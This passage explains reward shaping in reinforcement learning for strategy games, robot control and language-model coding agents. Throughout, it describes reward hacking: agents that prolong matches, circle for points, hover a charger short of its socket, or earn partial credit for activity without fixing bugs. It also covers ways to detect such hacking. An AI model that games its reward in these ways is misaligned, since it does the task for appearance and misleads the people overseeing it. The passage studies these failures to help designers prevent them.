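| Attack | 1 for each valid attack order | The true reward, plus the drop in distance between the enemy base and the agent's nearest unit |
| Produce combat units | 1 for each combat unit | 7 for each combat unit; 1 for each building and for harvesting or returning resources |
| Defeat a random enemy | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 5 for a win; 7 for each combat unit; 1 for harvesting or returning resources, for each worker and for each valid attack order; 0.2 for each building; 0.2 times the drop in distance |

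Only the last task is a full game with winning as its true reward. The weak opponent chose its actions at random, with attacking, harvesting and returning resources each five times as likely as other actions. Huang and Ontañón trained ten agents per method on each task with PPO and scored all of them on the true reward.

Agents trained on the true reward alone produced almost no combat units. In the full game, their mean outcome was −0.07, on a scale from −1 for always losing to 1 for always winning. Shaped rewards worked well in the two simpler tasks, where agents averaged 10 attack orders and 9.57 combat units per episode. In the full game, they raised the mean outcome only to 0.08, against an opponent that played at random.

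In one recorded match, a shaped agent built workers, barracks and combat units and attacked the enemy, but still had not won after 6,000 units of game time. Other shaped agents learned to attack early with their workers, which is an efficient way to beat this opponent. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the agents behaved differently because very different styles of play earned similar shaped rewards.

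Slow play is unsurprising given the size of the rewards. The agent gets 7 for a combat unit but only 5 for a win, which also ends the match and any chance of further reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, delaying a certain win by one step lowers its discounted value by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. An agent that can collect more than that per step by building or attacking gets a higher return by prolonging the match.

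In the production task, shaped agents harvested all the resources on the map before they produced any combat units, probably because the small rewards for harvesting were the easiest to find. In a real match, they would have had no army to defend against an early attack. One shaped agent had three combat units at time 1,410, while an agent trained with Huang and Ontañón's own method had three at time 890. Both kinds of training produced almost the same total number of units, so the task's score did not reveal the difference.

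### Borrowing actions from a shaped agent

Huang and Ontañón's method, action guidance, trains two agents on the same matches. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and a main agent learns only from the true reward. At each step, one of them chooses the action. In the first phase of training, the auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the time, so the main agent learns mostly from matches in which a competent agent is gathering, building and attacking. The auxiliary agent's share of the choices then falls steadily, usually to zero.

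The main agent has to learn from actions it did not choose, so each update weights an action by the main agent's probability of choosing it, divided by the acting agent's probability of choosing it. If the auxiliary agent picks an attack with probability 0.8 and the main agent would have picked it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over the whole match, which would make learning very erratic, so Huang and Ontañón limit the ratio at each step, as PPO does.

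The small game shows how this can end a stall. Suppose the auxiliary agent has learned to go to Flank and wait there for a bonus. The main agent chooses 5 per cent of the actions and, before it has learned anything, picks the assault half the time, so the chance of an assault on each step is 2.5 per cent. Over the 98 steps left after a quick arrival, the unit assaults in about 92 per cent of matches and wins half of those. The main agent therefore gets plenty of wins to learn from, even though the auxiliary agent never attacks.

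The method helps much less when the auxiliary agent takes a bad route. In the version of the game with two routes to Flank, if the auxiliary agent always took the fast route, the unit would almost never complete the covert one. The main agent would have to choose all ten steps itself, which happens about once in ten trillion attempts while its share is 5 per cent. Its share grows later, but by then it has learned to win some matches by the fast route.

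The main agent chooses among all the game's actions rather than among frozen sub-policies, so it can do things that no auxiliary agent learned.

### How much guidance helped

Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. In short adaptation, the auxiliary agent kept its 95 per cent share for 800,000 steps and lost it over the next million. In long adaptation, the two phases lasted 2 million and 7 million steps. In the mixed version, the share fell over 2 million steps to 50 per cent and stayed there. They ran each schedule with and without a rule that skips an agent's update whenever a batch of experience contains none of that agent's reward. The rule is meant to stop the main agent from settling on a poor policy after too many matches without reward.

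| Training | Combat units produced | Mean outcome in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Short adaptation | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Short adaptation, skipping | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Long adaptation | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Long adaptation, skipping | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
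| Mixed | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Mixed, skipping | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

The best guided agents reached a mean outcome of 0.52 and nearly always learned the early worker attack. One was about to win at time 440. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the gap between 0.52 and 0.08 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 0.52 is the best result of six guided versions, so it probably overstates the method's performance a little. The spread of 0.35 also means some runs did far worse than others.

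Short adaptation failed in the full game, doing no better than the win reward alone, presumably because the auxiliary agent stopped helping before the main agent had learned how to win. In the production task, short adaptation with skipping did well. Performance dropped while the main agent was taking over, but the agent then learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. Under long adaptation, the main agent kept the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting everything first, even though its own reward gave it nothing for harvesting. A designer therefore has to guess how long the guidance should last for the main agent to learn to win without also picking up the auxiliary agent's habits.

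The skipping rule makes the results harder to interpret. Long adaptation scored only 0.11 in the full game without the rule, about the same as the shaped reward, but it produced fewer combat units in the other task when the rule was used. Huang and Ontañón call the evidence on the rule inconclusive. The mixed agents did fairly well in the full game even though the shaped agent kept choosing half their actions, so the benefit cannot come only from removing the shaped agent's influence.

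### Similar shaped returns, different match results

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) later trained agents against much stronger opponents. Their shaped reward gave 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 4 for each combat unit, 1 for each resource harvested, each worker and each valid attack order, and 0.2 for each building. A win was worth two and a half combat units, up from less than one in the earlier reward. The researchers picked these weights by hand with very little tuning and acknowledge that an agent could still earn more from other useful actions than from winning outright. They did not raise the win reward further because, in their experience, very large rewards can make learning worse.

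They logged the shaped return and the match results separately. In almost all their experiments, runs that differed only in their random starting point reached similar shaped returns but could have drastically different win/loss records.

The same happened in a comparison of two ways of giving orders. One version of the agent chose an order for every square of the map at once, and the other went through its units one by one. The first version got a much higher shaped return because it built more barracks and combat units and harvested more efficiently, with three workers. Its match results were about the same as the other version's, though more efficient harvesting might help in some matches.

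The researchers dealt with this by training four agents for each design and keeping the one with the best win/loss record. They then tested each selected agent in 100 matches against each of 13 opponents. The best agent won 91 per cent of its matches after about 63 hours of training on a machine with one graphics processor. This is a strong result for a hand-picked reward that is not potential-based, but it comes from the best of four runs rather than a typical one.

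A win rate can itself be a proxy if all the matches are against one opponent. Agents trained only against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 μRTS competition, often lost to a simple program that attacked early with its workers. Training against four different programs helped and produced the best agent. That agent still struggled against a program that destroyed the agent's first barracks, which rarely happened in its other matches. After losing the barracks, the agent kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources.

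### A boat that never finished the race

Drift can go unnoticed for longer when designers assume that the game's own score measures success, as happened with the circling boat mentioned earlier. The boat, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), was playing CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets and get nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in a set of racing tests because it assumed that a high score would mean racing well.

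The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It often caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. Because circling earned more reward than finishing, this was not a case of poor exploration.

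DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This diagnosis is fair, but OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing, so making the target points potential-based would not have been enough. The designers would also have needed to reward finishing.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a much more elaborate shaped reward for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five "heroes", and this time it produced an agent that won. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base, and a match takes about 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they wrote the reward at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later.

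Each hero receives 5 for a win but 6 when its team destroys a barracks. A hero also receives 0.006 for every unit of gold, so 1,000 gold gives more reward than winning, at least early in a match. The designers set the reward for killing an enemy hero at −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, and they wanted to reduce the total. They modelled the reward function loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantees "do not apply here".

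Two features probably made stalling less attractive. First, the code subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, and OpenAI (2018) explained that this keeps the agents from finding situations where both sides gain. Second, the agent trained mostly against itself, and two identical teams that only collect gold earn nothing on average after the subtraction. But a team that collects gold faster than its opponent still benefits.

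The code also multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a match, and without this correction the large rewards near the end would dominate learning. As a side effect, winning counts for more relative to the other rewards as the match goes on. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.10, so destroying a barracks gives 0.6 while a win still gives 5.

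The designers also had to decide whether a hero should learn from its own reward or from its team's. They blended the two:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is the "team spirit". If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, it keeps the whole 1 when τ is 0 and gets 0.2 when τ is 1. Berner and colleagues wanted heroes that act for the team, so τ = 1 was the goal. They started lower because a hero learns basic skills faster when its reward depends mainly on its own actions. A two-level agent could use a similar schedule, first training *flank* mostly on arriving and later giving it a growing share of the reward for winning.

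OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 matches against the public, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned. An agent trained with hand-made subgoal rewards can therefore win at the highest level, even without a guarantee that those rewards match winning. The result does not show how much the reward weights mattered, because experiments on that scale were too expensive to repeat with many different rewards.

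### What happened with the win reward alone

In a smaller experiment at OpenAI, Berner and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was the match result. It learned much more slowly than the shaped agent, but to their surprise, it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating calculated from match results, compared with the program's 100. It seemed weaker than the shaped agent early in a match, but it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

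The researchers also had to change the discount factor for this run. In the normal set-up, a reward loses about two thirds of its value for every three minutes of delay, so at the start of a 45-minute match a win would count for less than a millionth of its value. They extended the time scale to an hour. The comparison changes both the reward and the discount factor, although a test with the old discount factor would have been pointless.

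An earlier experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota gave a similar result. According to OpenAI, the agent trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly than the agent trained with shaped rewards, and it stopped improving for a while midway through training. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best shaped agent. These ratings are on a different scale from the five-player ratings.

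A longer run also made one subgoal reward unnecessary. Good players use "creep blocking", walking in front of their own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. The designers had taught the one-against-one agent to do this with a special reward. Later, someone left a two-against-two agent training during a holiday, and it learned creep blocking without any reward for it.

In 2026 work on Generals.io, agents trained only on the match result reached superhuman play, and shaping gave a lead that shrank during training. The older Dota results fit that pattern, but they do not show whether the unshaped agents would eventually have caught up.

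The Dota project also shows that agents can win even when their reward is wrong. For a time, OpenAI's code contained a bug that gave agents a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which is an achievement in the game. Agents trained with the bug still beat amateur human players.

### Shaping for one opponent and not another

The right shaping reward can also depend on the opponent. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, studied this in a simulated game of capture the flag between two boats. They trained the defender against an easy attacker that followed a fixed path to the flag and back, and a hard one that steered away from the defender.

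The defender scores 2 points for tagging the attacker before it takes the flag and 1 point for tagging it afterwards. It loses 1 point when the attacker takes the flag and 2 when the attacker brings the flag home. It also loses 2 points if it leaves the field or is tagged. Kliem and Dasgupta multiplied these points by 50 to get the sparse reward, then added shaping rewards that encouraged the defender to get close to the attacker and penalised it for getting close to the edge of the field. They cite the potential-based formula, but their published shaping terms depend directly on the current distances. If they added those terms as written, the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies does not apply.

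With PPO, shaping generally shortened training. The boundary reward helped most against the easy attacker, because it taught the defender to stay near the middle of the field, where this attacker always passed. Against the hard attacker, staying near the middle left open water at the sides, and the reward for closing in worked better. Shaping also lowered the defender's final score against the hard attacker by about 20 per cent. Making both rewards twice as steep removed that loss but worsened results against the easy attacker.

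The reward for closing in and the boundary reward each helped alone but could interfere when combined. Against the hard attacker, a defender with both rewards chased its opponent off the field and lost points for it. Doubling the weight of the boundary reward fixed this under PPO, but under DQN the boundary reward had to be about eight times as large as the reward for closing in.

Shaping gave the most striking reduction in training time with DQN. Against the easy attacker, defenders reached their best result after 400,000 steps without shaping, 200,000 with the reward for closing in, 100,000 with the boundary reward and 50,000 with both. At 50,000 steps, the defender with both rewards tagged the attacker 11 times before it could take the flag. At the next three checkpoints, it made 7, 3 and 4 such tags. This decline could be drift, but the unshaped defender's results also fluctuated between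 checkpoints.

A third reward, for saving energy, gave the boat 0.5 for each step that it stayed still. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying still forever is worth 50, half as much as an early tag. The defender learned to sit beside its flag, let the hard attacker take it and tag the boat on its way out. The defender loses 1 point when the flag is taken and gains 1 for the late tag, so it gained nothing from a round that an early tag would have made worth 2. Its score fell by 50 to 60 per cent. Kliem and Dasgupta count this as a success because the boat saved energy and still played sensibly, but a designer who wants to win would consider it stalling.

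Shaping was most useful when the defender faced both attackers. Without shaping, a defender that met them in random order did not learn a stable policy within 800,000 steps, and one that met them one after the other forgot how to beat the first. A defender with both shaping rewards, at double steepness, learned to play well against both. Kliem and Dasgupta measured game score rather than matches won, and they used only two attackers, each following fixed rules. Still, their results suggest tuning a shaping reward against a range of opponents.

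### Letting wins choose the rewards

Designers can use match results to select the weights instead of setting them by hand. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) does this for capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams play for five minutes, and the team that captures more flags wins. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team, and each agent has its own reward for each kind.

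The researchers trained 30 agents at once, starting with randomly chosen rewards. Each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its own rewards, while the system selected which rewards to keep based on the agents' chances of winning. It periodically compared pairs of agents using ratings from their matches. If one was clearly more likely to win, the weaker agent copied its network, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent in either direction, and the agent played another 1,000 matches before it could change again.

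Agents trained on the match result alone learned nothing in this game. Agents trained on Quake's standard points improved and then levelled off below strong human players. Those points include 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, but no penalty for an enemy capture, which affects the result just as much. In the evolving population, rewards shifted from an early subgoal towards what decides the match. The reward for picking up the flag was high at first and fell later, while the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their own base towards the end of training.

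The finished agents won more often than strong human players, but they also had a more sophisticated network than the agents trained on standard points, so comparing the two sets of agents does not isolate the effect of the rewards. A test without opponents isolates it better. Agents trained in a population on standard points collected 14 flags per match, while similar agents with evolved rewards collected 23. Adding the more sophisticated network raised this to 37. The test measures navigation and teamwork, but not fighting.

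The designers still supplied the list of events and decided which were good and which were bad. The changes only scale a reward up or down, so an event that starts with a positive reward keeps one, even if it turns out to hurt the team.

Selection also needs enough variety in the starting bonuses. Suppose all 30 agents in the small game start with a bonus of 0.02 for each step in Flank. They wait forever unless the bonus is below 0.005. An agent whose bonus is cut by 20 per cent, to 0.016, still waits and wins no more often, so selection does not favour the smaller bonus. It would take seven such cuts in a row to get below the limit. If the bonuses instead start anywhere between 0.002 and 0.2, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about six of the 30 agents will start below the limit. Those agents can learn to assault and win, and the others can copy them. Jaderberg and colleagues started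 with a hundredfold range, but they still list greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations.

Another way to avoid hand-set weights is to train a second agent to choose the shaping rewards. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) has this agent pick a number at each step while shaping is switched on. The playing agent receives that number minus 1/γ times the previous one. After discounting, each number cancels against the next step's deduction, much as potentials do, so the second agent cannot change the best policy however badly it chooses. The evolved rewards in Quake can change the best policy, and a bad set disappears only if agents with better rewards beat the agents that use it.

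## Subgoal rewards in robot control and coding agents

In robot control, a language model can now write the shaping reward in place of a human designer. A system called Eureka uses the model to write several reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve the best one. The model receives only summary statistics for each reward term, so it cannot distinguish a robot that hovers from one that fumbles if both earn the same reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that also checks images of the robot. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward terms for them. After training, it uses a model that can read images to examine frames from recorded runs alongside the logged reward terms. It then scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and revises the subtasks and the reward.

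### A charger held in front of its socket

In one of the tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a charger and plug it in. It succeeds when the charger is within 5 millimetres of its target position and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the correct angle. In a published run, the arm gripped the charger by step 8, carried it to the socket and held it there in nearly perfect alignment until the episode ended, but it never received the reward for success.

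RDA's analysis attributed the stall to closeness and alignment rewards that had "saturated". That word is a little loose, since the closeness term levelled off at about 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. On the distance scale in the published reward code, 0.72 means the charger was about 16 millimetres short. Pushing it to the 5-millimetre mark would have raised the reward by 0.37 per step, so the reward still favoured insertion. But the slot has only half a millimetre of clearance, and a slightly crooked push presumably hits the front of the socket, while holding still let the arm keep the reward it was already getting.

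The old subtask asked the robot to move to the socket and align the plug with the opening, which a hovering robot has done. RDA's new version also requires gentle, stable contact at the opening. The revised reward has an extra term, paid only while the arm grips the charger:

2 × exp(−d / 0.01) × alignment

where d is the remaining distance in metres. Over the last 11 millimetres before success, this term rises by up to 0.83, more than twice as much as the old one. RDA also cut the reward for holding the charger steadily in the gripper.

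The published example does not cleanly compare results before and after the revision. The notes on the revision describe a different fault, in which the arm aligned the charger in mid-air because its distance reward was almost zero more than a few centimetres from the socket. The log also contains a lifting reward that the printed code lacks, so the pieces probably come from different drafts. Lee and colleagues give no success rate for this one revision, but they did measure the effect of each part of the system, averaged over the charger task and a task in which a humanoid robot pushes a package.

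| System | Rating for following the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Eureka, starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The same, with analysis of recorded runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A second language model produces the ratings from videos of the robots. Using these videos accounted for most of the improvement. The subtasks then helped mainly with plugging in the charger, which no other method in the study could do.

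### A package parked short of its target

A humanoid robot was supposed to push a package with both hands, but in one run it leaned its upper body against the package instead. To correct this, RDA multiplied the rewards for moving the package by a hand-contact score, taken from whichever hand had the worse contact. Multiplying keeps the robot from collecting the pushing reward without using its hands, which it could do if the score were only added. Over five rounds of revision, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the robot was already delivering the package reliably early on.

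This revision did not address another fault in the recorded run. The box came to rest close to the target by about step 312 of 500 and stayed there, so the episode never counted as a success. In the first reward published for this task, a delivery earns 8 and ends the episode. A motionless box just outside the target earns about 0.24 per step, which is worth 12 at the task's discount factor of 0.98 if it continues. The robot would therefore earn less by delivering the box than by leaving it there, just as the bonus for waiting in Flank made assaulting less rewarding than waiting. The run's log uses different names for some terms, so the robot may have trained on another draft, and this arithmetic may not explain why it stalled, but it does reveal a fault in the published code without a training run.

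In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues list such conflicts between early and late subtasks as an unsolved limitation.

Even so, the rewards generated by RDA and Eureka were useful. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded 90 per cent of the time and Eureka 87 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the benchmark's hand-written shaped rewards and 17 per cent for the success reward alone. On four humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, compared with 8 per cent for the hand-written rewards. RDA's clear advantage on these tasks was in how the robots performed them.

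### Faults in rewards that a language model wrote

A much less demanding diagnosis uses only the average reward and the success rate. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks, with rewards written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, but the task itself rewards only reaching the goal. On an eight-by-eight grid, agents trained on the model's first drafts of the reward succeeded 58 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most drafts either worked well or hardly worked at all.

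Two faults recurred. One was "reward flooding", where small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. When one draft gave 0.02 for each step forward, the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. The other was misreading the environment's code, such as by taking the numbers for turning and moving forward as compass directions. Rewards too small to have any effect were less common.

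The repair loop trains an agent for 500 episodes and then applies two rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent, the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 per cent, the shaping may be too weak. The language model receives its own code, the figures and any warnings, and writes a new version of the code, up to three times. A fresh agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

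| Task, success rate in per cent | No shaping | First draft | After the loop | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping helped a lot in the tasks with keys and doors. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mostly has to navigate, no shaped reward beat the unshaped reward.

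In one DoorKey run of the loop, the first draft of the reward gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At a discount factor of 0.99, the holding bonus could be worth up to 1.0, four times the bonus for the door. The agent succeeded in 29 per cent of its trial episodes. The next draft dropped the holding bonus and added one for exploring further to the right, and success rose to 67 per cent. After two more revisions and full training, it reached 99 per cent. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from dropping the holding bonus, because other terms changed at the same time.

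Wang and colleagues distinguish one-time milestones, which can still change the agent's preferred route, from repeated bonuses, which also reward it for prolonging the episode. The bonuses for reaching Flank and for waiting there differ in the same way. The language model is therefore instructed to provide milestones, with a record of which ones the agent has already reached. The agent does not see that record, so it may go back for a bonus it has already received, as in the small game.

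It is less clear that the loop itself helps. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the figures with no mention of typical faults, success fell to 68.6 per cent in DoorKey and 11.5 per cent in KeyCorridor. With a standing list of common faults but no specific warnings, success was 87.6 and 70.7 per cent, so much of the gain came from the list. In a stricter test, the model also had the list and a full description of the environment's code when it wrote the first draft. Across three language models and two tasks, revising that draft changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A designer who warns the model about per-step bonuses at the start may get most of the benefit without any loop.

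### Partial credit for looking busy

Rewards are very sparse for coding agents, which may read files, edit them and run commands for many turns before the tests show whether they have fixed the bug. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter language model on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects. The runs used GRPO, a method in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

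In the first run, only passing the tests earned a reward. Within about 30 training steps, the model had stopped exploring and its answers had shrunk to about four tokens (roughly, word fragments). The fourth run added partial credit for actions such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a list of code changes). Attempts at the same problem now earned different rewards, so the model had something to learn from. By the sixth run, after further changes to the training method, training stayed stable for 146 steps. But only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test, and the best rewards still came from the same problems as before.

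Verma concludes that partial credit kept training going but taught the model to be active instead of to repair bugs. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to reconcile with the average reward, which fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146. If the model had been getting better at earning credit for activity, the average should have risen. This was not drift as defined here, since neither the reward nor the pass rate was rising. Perhaps the model was already earning most of the available activity credit, but Verma gives no counts of edits or test runs that would settle this.

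Verma names several other plausible causes. The bugs may have been too hard for a model of this size, 280 problems is not many, and a single reward after about ten commands doesn't show which command mattered. None of the six runs removed the partial credit while keeping the later stabilising changes, so nobody knows how much harm the partial credit did.

### A progress score that cannot beat a pass

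Partial credit is safer if it measures how much of the work is correct. That is usually hard to measure, because somebody has to know what correct half-finished work looks like. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building each task from its solution. A program generates a complete and correct result, such as a retailer's database, damages the files in known ways and gives the agent the damaged version. The program has the right answer at every stage, so it can grade the agent's files after every turn.

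The progress score is

Φ(s) = Σ wᵥcᵥ(s)

where v runs over the stages of the work, the weights wᵥ add up to 1, and cᵥ is the lowest grade among stage v and all the stages it depends on. Correct sales totals computed from a wrong sales table earn nothing. Untouched files score 0, and the score reaches 1 exactly when the final check would accept the files. It falls again if the agent overwrites good work. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues also run 14 attempts to game the score, and all of them must get 0. Merely running commands would not earn an agent anything here.

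Hu and colleagues' reward for a whole run is 1 if the agent submits files that pass, plus 0.25 times the final progress score. A pass therefore earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. Neither the waiting bonus in Flank nor the published package reward guaranteed that success would earn more than failure. Prolonging a run doesn't increase the reward, since only the final files count. An agent that finishes the work but never submits it gets 0.25 instead of 1.25, so it has a strong reason to submit next time.

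The ordering holds for single runs but not for every pair of policies. Suppose one agent passes 10 per cent of the time and gets 90 per cent of the way when it fails. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33. Another agent passes 20 per cent of the time but gets only 10 per cent of the way when it fails, so its average is 0.27. Training would favour the first agent, although it passes half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the two pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit is not very reassuring for a weak agent on hard tasks, because all the policies it is likely to try may have pass rates within 20 points of each other.

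Potential-based shaping would avoid such reversals, but all failed runs would earn the same total, and GRPO would again learn nothing from a group of failures. Such groups are common, since an agent that passes 5 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts at a task 66 per cent of the time. When Hu and colleagues graded 192 attempts at versions of the retail task, none earned the reward for passing, yet the progress scores varied within each of the 24 groups. They deliberately gave up the guarantee of potential-based shaping to get this signal. Cipollone and colleagues avoided the same trade-off with a second learner, but Hu and colleagues train a single model on the biased reward.

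They tested the reward on a 9-billion-parameter model, which made five attempts at each of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a separate benchmark.

| Training | Average grade | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Reward for passing only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Reward for passing, plus the progress score itself on every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
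| Reward for passing, plus changes in the progress score | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

The progress reward improved the average grade but added only one solved task. That is too little to show that the agent finishes more work rather than getting further before it fails. The reward in the third row gives a repeated bonus for being in a good state, which encourages longer runs. Its agents did run longer, and more of them reached the length limit before submitting anything.

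A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, solved 3 of the 18 tasks before training and 5 after. On a subset of a harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, its pass rate per attempt rose from 4 to 10 per cent. Both gains are measured against the model before training, so the new training tasks may have contributed as much as the progress reward. The clearest benefit of the progress reward was a reduction in computing time. For the smaller model, each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with the progress reward and 16.7 with the reward for passing only, presumably because far fewer groups of attempts were wasted.

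### Checking a subgoal reward

A designer can catch many of these faults by logging the true outcome beside every reward term. Averages over a whole run are not enough. Verma's average reward of 0.181, for example, could come from a model fixing a few bugs or from one just running a lot of commands. In the charger task, the step-by-step log shows the closeness term flat from step 14 on with no success, so the designer knows where to look in the video.

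The log has to record a real measure of success. Wang and colleagues' simulated running robots had no test for success, so the code recorded a success rate of zero next to average rewards of around 2,000. The warning about uncompleted tasks fired every round, and the language model responded by removing useful reward terms. In one task, a hopping robot trained this way scored 525, against 882 for robots trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of episodes. False alarms may also occur in tasks that do have a success test. In KeyCorridor, switching off the warning raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, though with only three runs of each kind. It seems wiser to watch some recordings after a warning than to let it automatically trigger a rewrite of the reward.

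The log will also show which reward terms have reached their maximum or stopped rising. A term at its maximum can be fine, as the charger robot's gripping reward was from step 8. It is suspicious when every term has stopped rising and the task is still unfinished. The designer can then check whether staying put earns more reward than finishing, as it did for the package.

The most direct test is to remove a term from the reward, retrain the agent and compare the true outcomes. Hu and colleagues did this by training a model with only the reward for passing. Removing the term from a trained agent's score would not work, because the agent has already learned to pursue it.

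The number of runs this test needs depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five random starting points. In DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in success, so even a few runs with and without a term should reveal a large effect. For the hopping robot, it accounted for about 7 per cent, so comparing one run with the term to one without it would be nearly worthless. These estimates are rough, especially for the robot. The test still takes much less compute than an automated search. RDA trained 40 candidate rewards for each humanoid task, which took 240 to 360 GPU-hours, so retraining three times without a suspect term would add only about 18 to 27 GPU-hours.
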